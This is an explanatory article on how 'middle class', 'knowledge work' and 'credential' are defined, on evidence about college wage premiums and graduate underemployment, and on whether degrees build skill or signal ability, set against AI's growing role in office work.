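# Credentials, knowledge work and the middle class: who can earn a decent living as AI takes on office work

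## What do "middle class", "knowledge work" and "credential" mean?

The middle class is, loosely, the large group of households that are neither poor nor rich. For about forty years, the usual advice to young people in the United States who want to join or stay in it has been to get a college degree and then an office or professional job. Artificial intelligence (AI) now does a growing part of the work in those jobs, which raises the question of who will be able to earn a decent living, and how.

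Much of the disagreement over who can earn a decent living as AI takes on office work comes from how people define the terms. Economists, sociologists and politicians use "middle class" for different groups of people, and management writers use "knowledge work" for different jobs. Most of the evidence is American, and some of the terms have different meanings in other countries. Lind (2026), a columnist at the magazine UnHerd, notes that the British use "middle class" for what Americans call the upper middle class, and "working class" for what Americans call the lower middle class.

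### Income, living standard and status

Economists usually define the middle class by income. Pew Research Center's *The State of the American Middle Class* (2024) gives one of the most cited definitions, under which a household is middle class if its income, adjusted for household size, is between two-thirds and double the national median (the income that half of households fall below). For a household of three, that meant roughly $61,000 to $183,000 in 2022.

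The share of households counted as middle class depends heavily on the income band used. *Defining the middle class*, a survey of definitions from the Washington think tank Brookings, applied three popular bands to the same 2016 incomes and found shares ranging from 23% to 48%.

When a middle-class band moves with the median, households can also drop out of the bottom of it while getting richer. A shrinking band is therefore decent evidence of growing inequality but poor evidence of growing hardship. By Pew's count, the share of Americans in the middle fell from 61% in 1971 to 51% in 2023. Politicians often cite that fall as a sign of decline, but the upper-income share grew by eight points over the period and the lower-income share by only three. *The Middle Class Is Shrinking Because of a Booming Upper Middle Class* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, points out that if most households'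 incomes rise by 60% and those of households lower down rise by 55%, the middle-class share will fall. That is close to what happened between 1970 and 2022, when Pew found that median income rose 60% after inflation for middle-income households and 55% for lower-income ones.

Other writers define the middle class by its standard of living. Brookings quotes a 2010 Commerce Department report that lists middle-class goods as a home, retirement savings, health insurance, college for the children, a car for each adult and a yearly family holiday. Lind describes a more modest standard for the decades after the Second World War: a family home, at least one car and a television. Economic security is a related but stricter standard, because a family that has a house and cars could still lose them after a layoff. It means having enough steady income to cover housing, health care, children and old age,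 and to get through a job loss.

Class can also be defined by status, which depends on what people do, what they studied and how they see themselves. Sociologists, especially in Europe, tend to classify people by occupation, which does not match pay very closely. Brookings cites research in which elementary school teachers have high prestige for their earnings and truck drivers have low prestige for theirs. Self-description is an even looser measure. *Who Sees Themselves as Working Class?* (Shepard, Hartig and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 8,512 adults in which 60% said "working class" described them well, including half of those with a bachelor's degree and half of those with upper incomes. Yet when Gallup asked Americans in 2024 which class they belonged to, a slim majority chose the middle class. These results can both be right, because many people accept either label and their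 answers depend on the options they are given.

A hypothetical family shows how much the three meanings can differ. A couple with one child live in Honolulu. One repairs air-conditioning systems, having qualified with a community college certificate, and the other keeps accounts part time. Together they earn $87,460, the median household income in 2025 according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Income, Poverty and Health Insurance Coverage in the United States* (2026).

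- **Income:** They are middle class. Two-thirds of that median is about $58,300 and double is about $174,900, and a size adjustment for three people would not push them out of the band.
- **Living standard:** Probably not. Honolulu rents leave them unable to buy a home or save for retirement. In Wichita, Kansas, the same pay might cover most of the Commerce Department's list.
- **Status:** It depends who is asked. Neither has a bachelor's degree, so a researcher who draws the line there would call them working class, and they might well agree, as 67% of middle-income adults do in the Pew survey. Replace the repairer with a museum curator who has a doctorate and the same salary, and many people would rank the family higher.

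### Knowledge work, from clerks to surgeons

The management consultant Peter Drucker coined the term "knowledge work" in 1959. According to *The Once and Future History of Knowledge Work* (Parrott, 2024), he had in mind "high-level" professionals who apply theoretical and analytical expertise, often gained through formal education. Some later writers narrowed the term further. In Bunk's *The Rise and Fall of the Knowledge Worker*, the new knowledge workers are the well-paid technical staff of a global economy: data modelers, software developers, system designers, financial analysts and network engineers.

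For thinking about AI, it is more useful to define knowledge work broadly, as paid work that consists mainly of handling information, from clerical processing to professional judgement. Parrott's own history of the subject includes the clerks and administrators whom factories began to need during the Industrial Revolution. By this definition, a clerk who matches invoices to orders and a surgeon are both knowledge workers. The surgeon is a hard case because operating is skilled manual work, but much of the training goes into judgement, such as reading a scan, deciding whether to operate, and knowing what to do when something unexpected happens. Software that reads documents and images is relevant to both jobs, even though surgery requires many more years of study.

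Not all skilled work is called knowledge work. Parrott, a marketer, remarks that wiring a house takes immense skill and vast knowledge, yet nobody calls it knowledge work. Some knowledge workers also lack degrees. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Releases New Educational Attainment Data* (2025), 76.5% of people in professional occupations and 64.2% of those in management, business and finance had at least a bachelor's degree.

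Pay differs widely across the category too. Pew found that more than a third of workers in computing, management and finance lived in upper-income households, while the typical worker in office and administrative support lived in a middle-income one.

### Degrees, certificates and licences

A credential is a degree, certificate or licence that employers or the law accept as proof of competence. The three work differently.

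| Credential | Who grants it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | A college or university | Shows completion of a long course of study: typically two years for an associate degree, four for a bachelor's, more for a master's or doctorate |
| Certificate | A college, trade body or company | Shows completion of shorter training, or a pass in a test, for a particular skill; employers may ask for it |
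| Licence | A government or a board with legal powers | Gives permission to practise; working without it is against the law |

Many jobs require a combination of credentials. A doctor needs a degree and a licence, while an electrician in most American states needs a licence but no degree. Licences affect pay because they legally limit how many people can compete for the work. Lind argues that lawyers and doctors owe much of their affluence to professional associations that took control of licensing a century ago, and only some of it to intelligence. Critics call it credentialism when employers or regulators rely on credentials beyond what the work requires.

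Bachelor's degrees used to be rare. In 1960, 7.7% of adults aged 25 and over had four or more years of college, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Educational Attainment by Sex* (2003). The early figures are approximate because the Bureau counted years of college, not degrees, before 1993. By 1980 the share had more than doubled, to 16.2% according to Lind or 17.0% according to the Census table. The lower figure probably comes from the census taken every ten years, which the Bureau reports separately in *A Half-Century of Learning*, and the higher one from a household survey.

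It then more than doubled again, to 38.7% in 2024, according to Lind. This is consistent with the Census Bureau's separate shares for that year, 40.1% of women and 37.1% of men. Women have overtaken men since 1960, when the shares were 5.8% and 9.7%. Newsroom America's *37% of U.S. Adults Now Hold a Bachelor's Degree or Higher* (2026) reports a slightly lower 37% for 2025, or 89 million people, up from 58 million in 2010. This figure is lower because it comes from a different Census survey, not because the share fell. Some European countries have a higher share of graduates than the United States, according to Lind.

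About six in ten American adults still have no bachelor's degree. CC Daily's *DataPoints* (2025), from a news service for community colleges, breaks down the Census figures: 10.9% of adults have an associate degree as their highest qualification, 14% went to college but left without a degree, 27.9% finished high school and went no further, and 8.5% did not finish high school. The breakdown leaves out certificates and licences, so a licensed electrician who never went to college falls under "high school only". Counts of degrees therefore understate how many people have a recognised qualification for their work.

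Some graduates work in jobs that do not normally require a degree. Economists call this underemployment, a term that can also mean having too few hours of work.

### The college wage premium and log points

The college wage premium is the gap in pay between workers with a bachelor's degree and those with only a high school diploma. Among workers aged 25 to 64, it rose from about 35% in 1979 to nearly 80% in 2013, according to Brookings, which also counts people with higher degrees as graduates.

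Economists usually express the premium in log points, which means the difference between the natural logarithms of the two wages:

gap = ln(graduate wage) − ln(high school wage)

Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of the gap and subtracting one turns the gap back into a percentage. A gap of 0.60 log points gives *e*^0.60 = 1.82, so college graduates earn about 82% more. If the average high school graduate makes $50,000, the average college graduate makes about $91,000. Some papers multiply by 100 and write the same gap as 60 log points.

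A gap of 0.05 log points is about 5%, but a gap of 0.60 is about 82%, so reading log points as percentages is badly wrong for large gaps. Economists still use logs because a gap is the same size in both directions and changes over time can be added together. For example, if graduates earn 82% more than high school workers, then high school workers earn 45% less than graduates, but the log gap is 0.60 either way. The Brookings figures convert to about 0.30 and 0.59 log points, so the premium roughly doubled.

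The premium compares averages, and earnings vary widely around them. Among people whose highest degree is a bachelor's, Brookings estimates median lifetime earnings of about $1 million for English majors and $1.56 million for finance majors, compared with $0.58 million for high school graduates. The premium also doesn't measure what college teaches, because graduates might have earned more anyway. According to signalling theory, education raises earnings partly because it reveals ability a worker already had. The premium can also change with demand for workers. Skill-biased technological change is technical change that raises employers' demand for more-educated workers relative to less-educated ones.

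### Tasks, AI exposure and what AI can do in an office

A job is a bundle of tasks, and machines generally take over tasks before they take over whole jobs. An insurance claims clerk, for example, reads forms, checks them against the policy, enters data, calls customers, spots suspicious claims and calms down angry people. Routine tasks follow explicit rules, so programmers could automate them long before modern AI. Checking a date against a policy is routine, but calming someone down is not. Some tasks also require expertise, the ability to do a specific thing that most people cannot do without training. Expertise limits who can enter a job, so it strongly affects what the job pays.

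AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. A common method is to list the occupation's tasks, judge whether AI could do each one or make it much faster, and add up the results. If the clerk has ten tasks of equal length and AI could help with six, exposure is 60%. That figure doesn't show whether the insurer has bought the software, whether a regulator requires a human decision, or whether the clerk will end up with higher pay, lower pay or no job. Parrott reports that Pew, Brookings and the consultancy McKinsey all expect exposure to be highest among more-educated workers in higher-paid fields such as computing, finance, law and management. These forecasts are about where AI will be relevant and don't predict who will lose out.

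Exposure estimates also go out of date quickly. When Parrott was writing in November 2024, new models were striking because they could write code, create images and complete legal documents. By the end of 2026 the strongest systems work as agents. A user sets a goal, and the system plans the steps, searches for information, opens files, runs programs and returns a report, a spreadsheet or working software. In programming, agents often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes, and someone has to answer for the result. Automating physical work is further off. Lind, writing in February 2026, expected that computers would soon draft wills, diagnose patients and grade papers, but thought it would be some time before robots could replace nurses, police officers or mechanics.

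## Did office work become the main route to a decent living, even for people unsuited to it?

Many critics of mass higher education believe that Western countries pushed too many people towards degrees and desk jobs. Their argument has four steps:

1. Well-paid jobs for people without degrees became scarcer.
2. Schools, politicians and employers steered young people towards college.
3. Employers, and society more widely, rewarded cognitive aptitude (a talent for exams and for handling information) above aptitude for manual or caring work.
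4. Many people therefore trained for work that did not suit them.

There is fairly good evidence that other routes narrowed and that young people were often advised to go to college. The evidence that office work became the main route to a decent living even for people unsuited to it is much weaker. In a large Texas study, students who were barely admitted to university earned more, on average, because they went. Some graduates in disappointing jobs had plenty of ability, but there were too few openings.

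### Goodhart's version and Lind's

In *Head, hand and heart* (2018), an essay for Engelsberg Ideas, the British journalist David Goodhart divides human aptitudes into "head" (analytical intelligence), "hand" (craft and manual skill) and "heart" (care and emotional intelligence). Goodhart argues that Western economies once had a place for people of middling or low cognitive ability, in semi-skilled factory jobs, on the land and in the armed forces. As those jobs dwindled and demand for analytical skill grew, graduates pulled ahead in pay and esteem. Goodhart cares most about esteem, because half the population will always be in the bottom half of the ability range and those people need a valued place in society too. Most of the examples are British. More than 90% of members of Parliament were graduates, for instance, while fewer than 10,000 young people had started proper construction apprenticeships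 in the previous year.

Lind argued in February 2026 that there were never enough professional jobs to go round. Between 1945 and the 1980s, the United States had a mass *lower* middle class of unionised workers, skilled artisans, minor officials, small business owners and farmers, who did not need degrees to join it. From the Reagan and Clinton years onwards, politicians, executives and universities redefined success as the life of an affluent lawyer, doctor or executive, and told people that a degree would get them there. Lind concludes that half or more of college-educated professionals now belong to a "pseudo-upper middle class", with the diploma but without the income to match. Lind thinks this class was bound to shrink anyway, and that AI may only speed that up.

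Goodhart and Lind agree that too many people went to university but disagree about why that matters. Lind says little about aptitude. On Lind's account, even a brilliant graduate can end up working in a shop because there are too few professional jobs. Goodhart would object even if every graduate found a professional job, because cleaners and carers would still have low pay and low status. They also disagree about the causes. Goodhart emphasises the demand for analytical skills in the computer age, whereas Lind denies that technology forced the change and blames fashion, misguided reforms and the self-importance of professionals.

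### Fewer routes and a lot of advice

In 1980, most Americans earning a comfortable wage did not have a bachelor's degree. Among prime-age workers earning between $60,000 and $80,000 in today's money, only 29% had one, according to Forbes' *Some College Graduates Are Taking Lower-Paying Jobs* (2024).

Young people who stop at high school have fallen far behind other earners since the 1960s. *Has the Position of College Graduates Worsened* (2026), from the left-wing think tank People's Policy Project, reports that the median high school graduate aged 25 to 34 earned 3% less than the median for all earners in 1964 and 32% less in 2024. These figures overstate how much prospects worsened for any given person, because when few people went to college, the high school group included many able people who would have degrees today.

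A degree became the most heavily recommended route to a decent living, but other routes stayed open. About six in ten American adults have no bachelor's degree, yet Pew counts just over half of Americans as middle class and others as richer. At least one adult in ten must therefore live in a middle-class or richer household without a degree, and the true share is surely much higher.

As late as 2013, Barack Obama was still recommending college, calling higher education an "economic imperative", according to *The changing value of a college degree* (2026), a New Republic article. Lenders had little reason to advise more caution. The economist Luigi Zingales, a host of the Chicago Booth podcast episode *Is the College Promise Broken?*, says that American borrowers cannot escape student loans through bankruptcy, so lenders do not have to ask whether a course is worth the money. He adds that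 Italy has also long had underemployed graduates, but that college there costs much less.

It is harder to say how many people went to college because of politicians' advice. The college wage premium roughly doubled between 1979 and 2013, so a school leaver who considered only pay would probably have made the same choice. The advice has also become much less persuasive. *The Misplaced Panic Over "Underemployed" College Graduates* (Wildavsky, 2026) cites an October Gallup poll in which a record low of 31% of Americans called a college education "very important".

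### Did employers reward the head over the hand and heart?

The rising college wage premium partly supports Goodhart's claim, but the premium measures the reward for education, and his claim is about aptitude. McPherson, in *Examining the Human Costs of a Narrow Meritocracy*, a 2021 review of Goodhart's book, argues that "head", "hand" and "heart" are poor categories for sorting jobs. Goodhart's head workers are roughly everyone with a bachelor's degree. His hand workers are nearly everyone else, including cashiers and data-entry clerks, whose work is not especially manual. He counts nurses and teachers as heart workers, even though in the United States they have degrees and their work requires a lot of thought. Goodhart concedes much of this in his concluding section and calls the book's title misleading.

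McPherson also complains that the book is energetic but offers little evidence, and notes that top jobs do not always go to the most educated. Just over half of the chief executives of the 100 largest American companies have no education beyond a bachelor's degree. This is a modest objection, since a chief executive with a bachelor's degree is still a graduate. McPherson suspects that Goodhart could have reached much the same conclusions without the three categories.

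Some caring jobs require a degree and others do not, so comparing them can help show whether employers undervalue care itself or work that doesn't require a degree. *Talent Disrupted* (Hanson, Salerno and colleagues, 2024) found low rates of underemployment among graduates who studied education or health subjects such as nursing. Goodhart's examples of undervalued care are mostly jobs like social care and childcare, which people can often enter without a degree. The credential may therefore matter more than the kind of aptitude, though low underemployment means only that these graduates tend to get graduate-level jobs, which do not necessarily pay well.

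### Who counts as unsuited?

Researchers cannot directly observe whether a person suits office work, so they have to rely on indirect measures, such as entering college with weak grades or test scores, dropping out, ending up in a job that did not need the degree, and being unhappy at work. None of these is very good on its own. People drop out because they run out of money as well as because they struggle, and a recession can leave a talented graduate working in a shop.

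Dropping out of college is common. The Washington Times (2026), citing a Bipartisan Policy Center analysis, reports that 61% of students who started a four-year degree in 2019 finished within six years, and that more than 37 million Americans have left college without finishing. They earn little more than people who never went. Among full-time workers aged 22 to 27, Hanson and colleagues put median pay at $35,000 for those who left college without a degree and $32,000 for those who never attended. That is a difference of 9%, before accounting for the time they spent studying and any money they borrowed.

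There is much less evidence on dissatisfaction, which does not always accompany underemployment. *Among underemployed college graduates, the role of class looms large* (LSE USAPP blog, 2017) describes interviews with graduates, some of whom had taken jobs below their qualifications because they were still looking for a career they would love. One was content to work in retail in the meantime.

### Where the 52% comes from

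The most quoted evidence that college fails people is that 52% of graduates are in jobs that do not require a degree one year after finishing, and 45% still are after ten years. Lind uses these underemployment figures to argue that college was a bad decision for around half of graduates, and credits them to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They come from *Talent Disrupted*, a report by the Burning Glass Institute and the Strada Institute for the Future of Work.

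Hanson and colleagues used a database of online career histories, including those of about 10.8 million people whose highest degree was a bachelor's. Professionals are more likely than shop workers to post their careers online, so the researchers reweighted the data to match census figures for each occupation. At various points after graduation, they counted a person as underemployed if fewer than half of the workers in that person's occupation had a bachelor's degree or needed one.

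The figures leave out everyone who went on to a higher degree, including all the doctors and lawyers, and Wildavsky points out that this is 38% of graduates. If all of them had graduate-level jobs, the ten-year underemployment rate for all graduates would be about 28% (45% of the remaining 62%). The true figure would be somewhat higher, because some people with master's degrees are underemployed too. The 52% is also old. It describes people who graduated in 2011–12, when the job market was still recovering from the financial crisis, according to *Rethinking Underemployment* (Strohl, Morris and colleagues, 2026).

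The New York Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, publishes data going back to 1990 on underemployment among graduates, including those with higher degrees. It counts graduates as underemployed if their jobs don't need a degree, based on a government survey of the education each occupation requires. By this measure, 42.5% of graduates aged 22 to 27 were underemployed at the end of 2025, the highest rate since 2020. Wildavsky gives 42% for June 2026, and 34% for graduates of all ages.

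Lu, Zingher and Riehl report in *The Changing College-to-Work Transition and The Rise of Precarious Graduates* that underemployment among recent graduates has hovered around 40% for decades. The number of graduates has soared over that time. This is awkward for Lind's argument, because if colleges had simply produced graduates faster than the economy produced graduate jobs, the rate should have climbed. Lind could reply that employers hid the surplus by asking for degrees in jobs that never used to need them. People's Policy Project distrusts the underemployment data for this reason and calls a job that requires a degree "a moving target".

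Lind also notes that only 19.3% of American job postings in 2025 required a bachelor's degree, although around 40% of the population has one. But postings are a poor guide to the jobs people hold, because a restaurant that replaces its waiters every few months advertises far more often than a school that keeps its teachers for years.

The share of graduates counted as underemployed depends heavily on how researchers classify jobs. Strohl and colleagues at Georgetown University applied several rules to the same group of workers, people aged 25 to 54 with bachelor's degrees and full-time, year-round jobs. Under the usual rule, which relies on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' judgement of what a newcomer to the occupation needs, 37% were underemployed. The rate fell to 32% when the researchers counted any occupation where most workers have degrees as graduate work, and to 24% when degree holders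 only had to be the largest group in the occupation. Another method keeps the Bureau's judgement but stops counting most graduates as underemployed if they earn enough more than less-educated workers in the same occupation. That gives 22%, according to *Rethinking Underemployment*, a summary of their report from Georgetown's Center on Education and the Workforce.

| Source | Graduates covered | What counts as a graduate job | Underemployed |
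|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and colleagues | Bachelor's as highest degree, one year after graduating | At least half of workers have or need a bachelor's | 52% |
| Hanson and colleagues | Same, ten years after graduating | Same | 45% |
| New York Fed | Bachelor's or higher, aged 22–27, end of 2025 | Government survey says the job needs a degree | 42.5% |
| Strohl and colleagues | Full-time workers aged 25–54 | A newcomer needs a degree | 37% |
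| Strohl and colleagues | Same | Most workers have a degree | 32% |
| Strohl and colleagues | Same | Degree holders are the largest group | 24% |
| Georgetown University Center on Education and the Workforce | Same | A newcomer needs a degree, or graduates earn much more | 22% |

Advertising sales agents and photographers show why the rules give different results. The Bureau says that a high school diploma is enough to enter either job, so by its standard every graduate in them is underemployed. But 70% of advertising sales agents and 61% of photographers have degrees, so both are graduate jobs under the majority rule. Under the pay rule, only advertising sales qualifies. Agents with a bachelor's degree earn $97,200, 78% more than those with only a high school diploma. Photographers with a bachelor's degree earn just 21% more, below the roughly 40% that Strohl and colleagues treat as a sign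 of graduate-level work.

The lower estimates also have problems. If a glut of graduates leads employers to hire them as receptionists, reception work will eventually count as a graduate job under the majority rule, and the statistics will no longer show the glut. The pay rule assumes that graduates earn more because they use what they learned, when they may have been more capable to begin with. Between a fifth and two-fifths of established graduates are probably in jobs that do not need their degree, and the share is probably higher just after graduation.

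### Students who only just got in

To find out whether people would have been better off without college, researchers need to compare students with similar people who did not get in, which underemployment rates do not do. Public universities often set a minimum score on the SAT or ACT, the standard American admission tests. Applicants just above the minimum are almost identical to those just below it, so if the higher scorers later earn more, admission is the likely reason.

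Seth Zimmerman's *The Returns to College Admission for Academically Marginal Students* (2014) compared applicants just above and just below the grades needed for a large public university in Florida, and found that admission raised earnings by about 22%. The early American studies covered only a handful of institutions. Mountjoy's *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2026), the largest so far, covers all 35 public universities in Texas and hundreds of admission cut-offs.

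Scoring just above a cut-off raised an applicant's chance of admission by 27 percentage points and the chance of enrolling at that university by 15 points. The increase in enrolment is well below 100 points because universities also admit some people below the cut-off, and some people above it go elsewhere. Mountjoy essentially divides the change in later outcomes at the cut-off by the change in enrolment to find the effect on students whose enrolment depended on the cut-off. If average earnings rose by 1.2% at the cut-off, for example, the gain for those students would be 1.2 ÷ 0.15, or 8%.

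The gain was in fact 8%. Students who got in earned less at first, because more of them were still studying. Their earnings caught up about six years after they applied, and from the eighth year they consistently earned more, by about $3,300 a year. They were also 12 percentage points more likely to get a bachelor's degree. Grants covered nearly all of their extra tuition, but the students still borrowed about $5,300 more. Mountjoy estimates that the return is 26% a year on the students' own investment and 16% for society, which pays most of the cost.

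This is strong evidence that colleges do not harm the students they only just admit. These students were poorly prepared by university standards, but their earnings rose, which should not have happened if office work did not suit people like them.

The study provides less evidence about people with very low attainment and people who would otherwise have learned a trade. The students at the cut-offs were weak compared with their classmates but fairly typical of high school graduates, and people who scored far below the line, or never applied, may be quite different. Only 6% of the students at the cut-offs would have skipped higher education if they had missed them. Half would have gone to another four-year college and most of the rest to a two-year community college, so the study mainly compares more college with less college. The benefit was larger for those who would not otherwise have started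 at a four-year college.

Nearly half of the students above the cut-off had no bachelor's degree ten years after applying. NBER's *New Evidence on the Returns to Attending College*, a summary of the study, reports that about 53% of them had one, compared with about 41% of those below the cut-off. The 8% average includes the students who did not graduate, so it could combine a large gain for graduates with a small gain, or even a loss, for the others.

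Students from low-income families also gained less. They spent longer in college but completed fewer degrees, and they chose lower-paying subjects. This fits a longer trend found by the economists Zachary Bleemer and Sarah Quincy, whose research is described in *Earning Less as a College Graduate if Your Parents Were Low-Income* (Van Galen, 2026). The relative wage premium for these students has halved since 1960. Going to college still pays for them, but the standard advice has worked better for their richer classmates.

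### Disappointed graduates

Even if college pays for marginal students, many graduates are unhappy with the result. Noam Scheiber, a labour reporter at the New York Times, follows some of them in his book *Mutiny*. One works in an Apple store and can barely pay her bills, according to a review in Washington Monthly (2026). On the Chicago Booth podcast, Scheiber says that college has become a worse investment but not a terrible one, and that the main problem is the gap between what graduates expected and what they got. Among the reasons he gives are that office software took over some white-collar work, hospitals and pharmacy chains merged, and many more people went to college, often to less selective or for-profit institutions where the returns are lower. He adds that many graduates used to fall back on decently paid jobs that did not require a degree, such as insurance agent, but these jobs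 began to decline in about 2002.

Eric Levitz replied in Vox's *The myth of the downwardly mobile college graduate* that the typical graduate is not doing badly. Scheiber is right that a growing share of underemployed graduates have low-wage jobs. But the New York Fed series that Scheiber uses also shows less underemployment than in the 1990s, so a smaller share of recent graduates were in low-wage work in 2023 (4.5%) than thirty years earlier. Among graduates of all ages, the share was 2.2%. The median graduate's pay also rose after inflation between 2000 and 2025, and rose slightly relative to that of high school graduates. Levitz concedes that recent graduates have had a higher unemployment rate than the workforce as a whole for five years, which is very unusual.

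Levitz has the better evidence on the typical graduate. Hanson and colleagues find that 88% of underemployed graduates are in jobs that need no more than a high school diploma, but many of those jobs do not count as low-wage. The most common are information and record clerks, followed by sales supervisors and shop workers, with secretaries not far behind. Many underemployed graduates therefore have office jobs, though not the ones they studied for. Young graduates in such jobs earn about $40,000 when they work full time, compared with $60,000 for those in graduate-level jobs and $32,000 for high school graduates.

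People's Policy Project thinks both writers overlook rank. In 1964 the typical young worker with a bachelor's degree earned more than 64% of all earners, but by 2024 that had fallen to 55%. Some decline was inevitable, because there are now too many graduates for all of them to rank near the top. Someone at the 55th percentile today may well live better than someone at the 64th did in 1964. But many families expected college to lead to the upper middle class, and for the typical young graduate it no longer does. Lu and colleagues also note that once debt is subtracted, the return to a degree is negligible or even negative for some groups.

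The disappointed graduates were not necessarily unsuited to the work they trained for. One of Scheiber's subjects studied video game design at the University of Texas at Dallas and became creative director of the team in a selective class where students build a real game. After graduating with $70,000 of debt, this designer struggled even to get interviews at the major studios and took a job testing games. Universities had marketed the subject as a technical qualification with plenty of openings, but Scheiber thinks it was closer to going to acting school. The designer's problem was too many graduates for too few jobs, as Lind would expect, rather than a lack of aptitude.

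## Do degrees build skill or only certify it?

Mountjoy's Texas study shows that college raised the pay of students who barely got in, but not why. They may have learned things that made them more productive. Employers may have paid extra because people with degrees tend to be capable, whatever they studied. Or the degree may have let these students into jobs that other people could have done just as well.

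Which of these is true matters little to a student deciding whether to enrol, because the pay is the same in each case, but it matters a lot for predicting the effect of AI. If degrees build skill, they lose value when software supplies the same skill cheaply. If they certify ability, they may lose value because AI makes the proof easy to fake. If they mainly restrict who can enter a job, they can keep their value for as long as the restriction lasts, even when the work becomes easy.

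### Skill, proof or barrier

In human capital theory, which the economist Gary Becker developed in the 1960s, education is an investment. Students give up wages and pay fees now, become more productive, and earn more later because employers pay for productivity. A nurse who has learned to calculate doses is worth more to a hospital than one who hasn't, with or without a certificate.

Signalling theory assumes that employers find out how productive people are only after hiring them. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) compared hiring to buying a lottery ticket for this reason. Employers have to judge applicants by what they can see, including education, which applicants, unlike their age, can change by spending money, time and effort. Education can separate good workers from weaker ones only if good workers find it easier to get. If everyone found it equally hard,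 everyone would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing from it.

In *The Credential Society* (1979), the sociologist Randall Collins argued that groups who already have good jobs use credentials to keep other people out and their own pay up, a process known as closure. On this view, as degrees spread, these groups demand higher ones even if the work has not changed. Under both closure and signalling, employers may require degrees the work does not call for. But under signalling, employers learn from degrees who is more capable, whereas closure shuts out people who would have done the job just as well.

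The accounts are compatible. Medical school teaches anatomy, weeds out people who cannot cope with the workload, and limits the number of doctors.

### Spence's two groups

In Spence's example, Group I workers produce 1 unit of value for an employer and Group II workers produce 2. The employer cannot tell them apart but can see how much education, *y*, each worker has. Education teaches nothing useful in this example. It costs Group I workers *y* and Group II workers *y*/2, perhaps because Group II workers find studying easier.

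Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, is a Group II worker, and pays those people 2 and everyone else 1. Nobody will then get more education than *y\**, because the extra brings no reward, and nobody will get a smaller amount than *y\** except zero. With *y\** set at 1.5, the choices look like this:

| | Pay without education | Pay with education | Cost of education | Pay minus cost | Best choice |
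|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group I | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | No education |
| Group II | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | Education |

Only Group II workers get educated, so the employer's belief is right and the arrangement lasts. More generally, Group I skips college if 1 > 2 − *y\**, or *y\** > 1, and Group II attends if 2 − *y\**/2 > 1, or *y\** < 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the groups.

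An education requirement of 1.9 sorts people no better than one of 1.1, but it leaves Group II workers with 1.05 after costs instead of 1.45. Employers could therefore end up requiring far more education than they need to sort workers, and no single worker could safely refuse to get it. Spence also shows that men and women of equal ability could face different requirements, such as 1.1 for men and 1.9 for women, without any employer being prejudiced, because each would judge applicants by its experience with earlier ones of the same sex.

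Signalling can even leave both groups worse off. If the groups are equal in size and nobody gets any education, the employer pays everyone the average, 1.5. With the education requirement at 1.5, Group I gets 1 and Group II gets 1.25 after the cost of education. Group II, the more capable workers, gains only if it is a small enough share of the population. If it makes up a fifth, the average is 1.2, slightly less than the 1.25 its members get with the requirement.

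Spence knew the example was exaggerated. Real education teaches people things, and matching people to the right jobs has some value to society. But the example shows that a degree could be a good investment for each student without increasing what the country produces.

### Is the diploma worth anything on its own?

People who finish a degree earn more than people who drop out shortly before the end, although both have spent almost as long in class. Economists call this the sheepskin effect, after the material once used for diplomas. The economist Bryan Caplan, who reviewed estimates of the effect in *The Case Against Education* (2018), regards it as strong evidence for signalling. The estimates he collected range from 3% to 27% for a high school diploma and from 24% to 58% for a college degree, according to *Ability Bias, Diploma Signaling, or Human Capital* (Kejriwal, Li and Totty, 2025).

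It is hard to isolate the effect of a degree because graduates differ from dropouts in other ways. Graduates may have learned more each year or be more persistent, and employers would value both even without a certificate. Csillag (2025) found that Hungarian students who left university without a degree took longer to find a full-time job than those who graduated, earned less at first, and started in somewhat less skilled work. These findings fit signalling, but they also fit the simpler explanation that the dropouts were weaker students.

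*The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Clark and Martorell, 2014) gets round this problem by using the exit exams that some American states require for a high school diploma. Like Mountjoy, Clark and Martorell compared students just above and just below the cut-off, so any gap in earnings should come from the diploma itself. They used records from Florida and Texas for students who took the exam at the end of their last year, when they had few chances left to pass. Passing raised the chance of getting a diploma by about 50 percentage points, but earnings barely changed. In a 2010 version of the paper, the diploma's estimated effect on earnings was within 1% of zero, and the results ruled out an effect above about 7%.

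This is the cleanest evidence on the subject, and it goes against signalling for high school, though it may not apply to college. Clark has suggested that employers learn about school leavers from interviews and from watching them work, and that they rarely check whether an applicant has a diploma. A bachelor's degree is easier to verify and may reveal more than an interview.

Caplan admired the study, but considering all the evidence, he still attributes about 80% of the return to education to signalling and 20% to skill. In a blog post on the study, *Martorell and Clark's "The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma"*, he concedes that a sheepskin effect could in principle reflect skill, because a course might be of little use until it is finished, like a car with three tyres. But he thinks that what students learn has too little to do with their later jobs to explain what they earn. In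 *Labor Economists vs. Signaling*, he acknowledges that most labour economists who study education regard signalling as a distraction.

One of Caplan's critics, Noah Smith, argued in *A follow up on college and signaling* (2015) that college teaches directly useful skills, such as writing, arguing, programming and working in groups, and has other benefits that are harder to measure. Caplan called the appeal to unmeasured benefits evasive, but the same objection applies to any estimate that counts whatever is left unexplained as signalling.

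Another reply is that if a degree pays only because employers can't tell how capable applicants are, its value should shrink once they see how people work. Kejriwal and colleagues note that studies built on this idea usually find a limited role for signalling. One of them, *Signaling and Employer Learning with Instruments* (Aryal, Bhuller and Lange, 2021), uses changes in Norway's compulsory schooling laws. When employers know that a law kept someone in school, they have no reason to treat the extra schooling as a sign of talent, so any rise in pay must come from skill. When they don't know, the rise reflects both skill and signalling. By comparing the two cases, the researchers attribute 70% of the return to productivity and 30% to signalling.

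Kejriwal and colleagues reach nearly the opposite result for the United States. They tracked how people's wages changed with their education in a long-running survey, and used this to estimate abilities that tests miss. They attribute 47% of the apparent return to schooling to ability people already had, 39% to the signalling effect of diplomas and 14% to skills learned. If ability is excluded, signalling accounts for 74% of the remaining return and skills for 26%. Nearly all of the diploma effect comes from college. The high school diploma matters very little, as Clark and Martorell also found.

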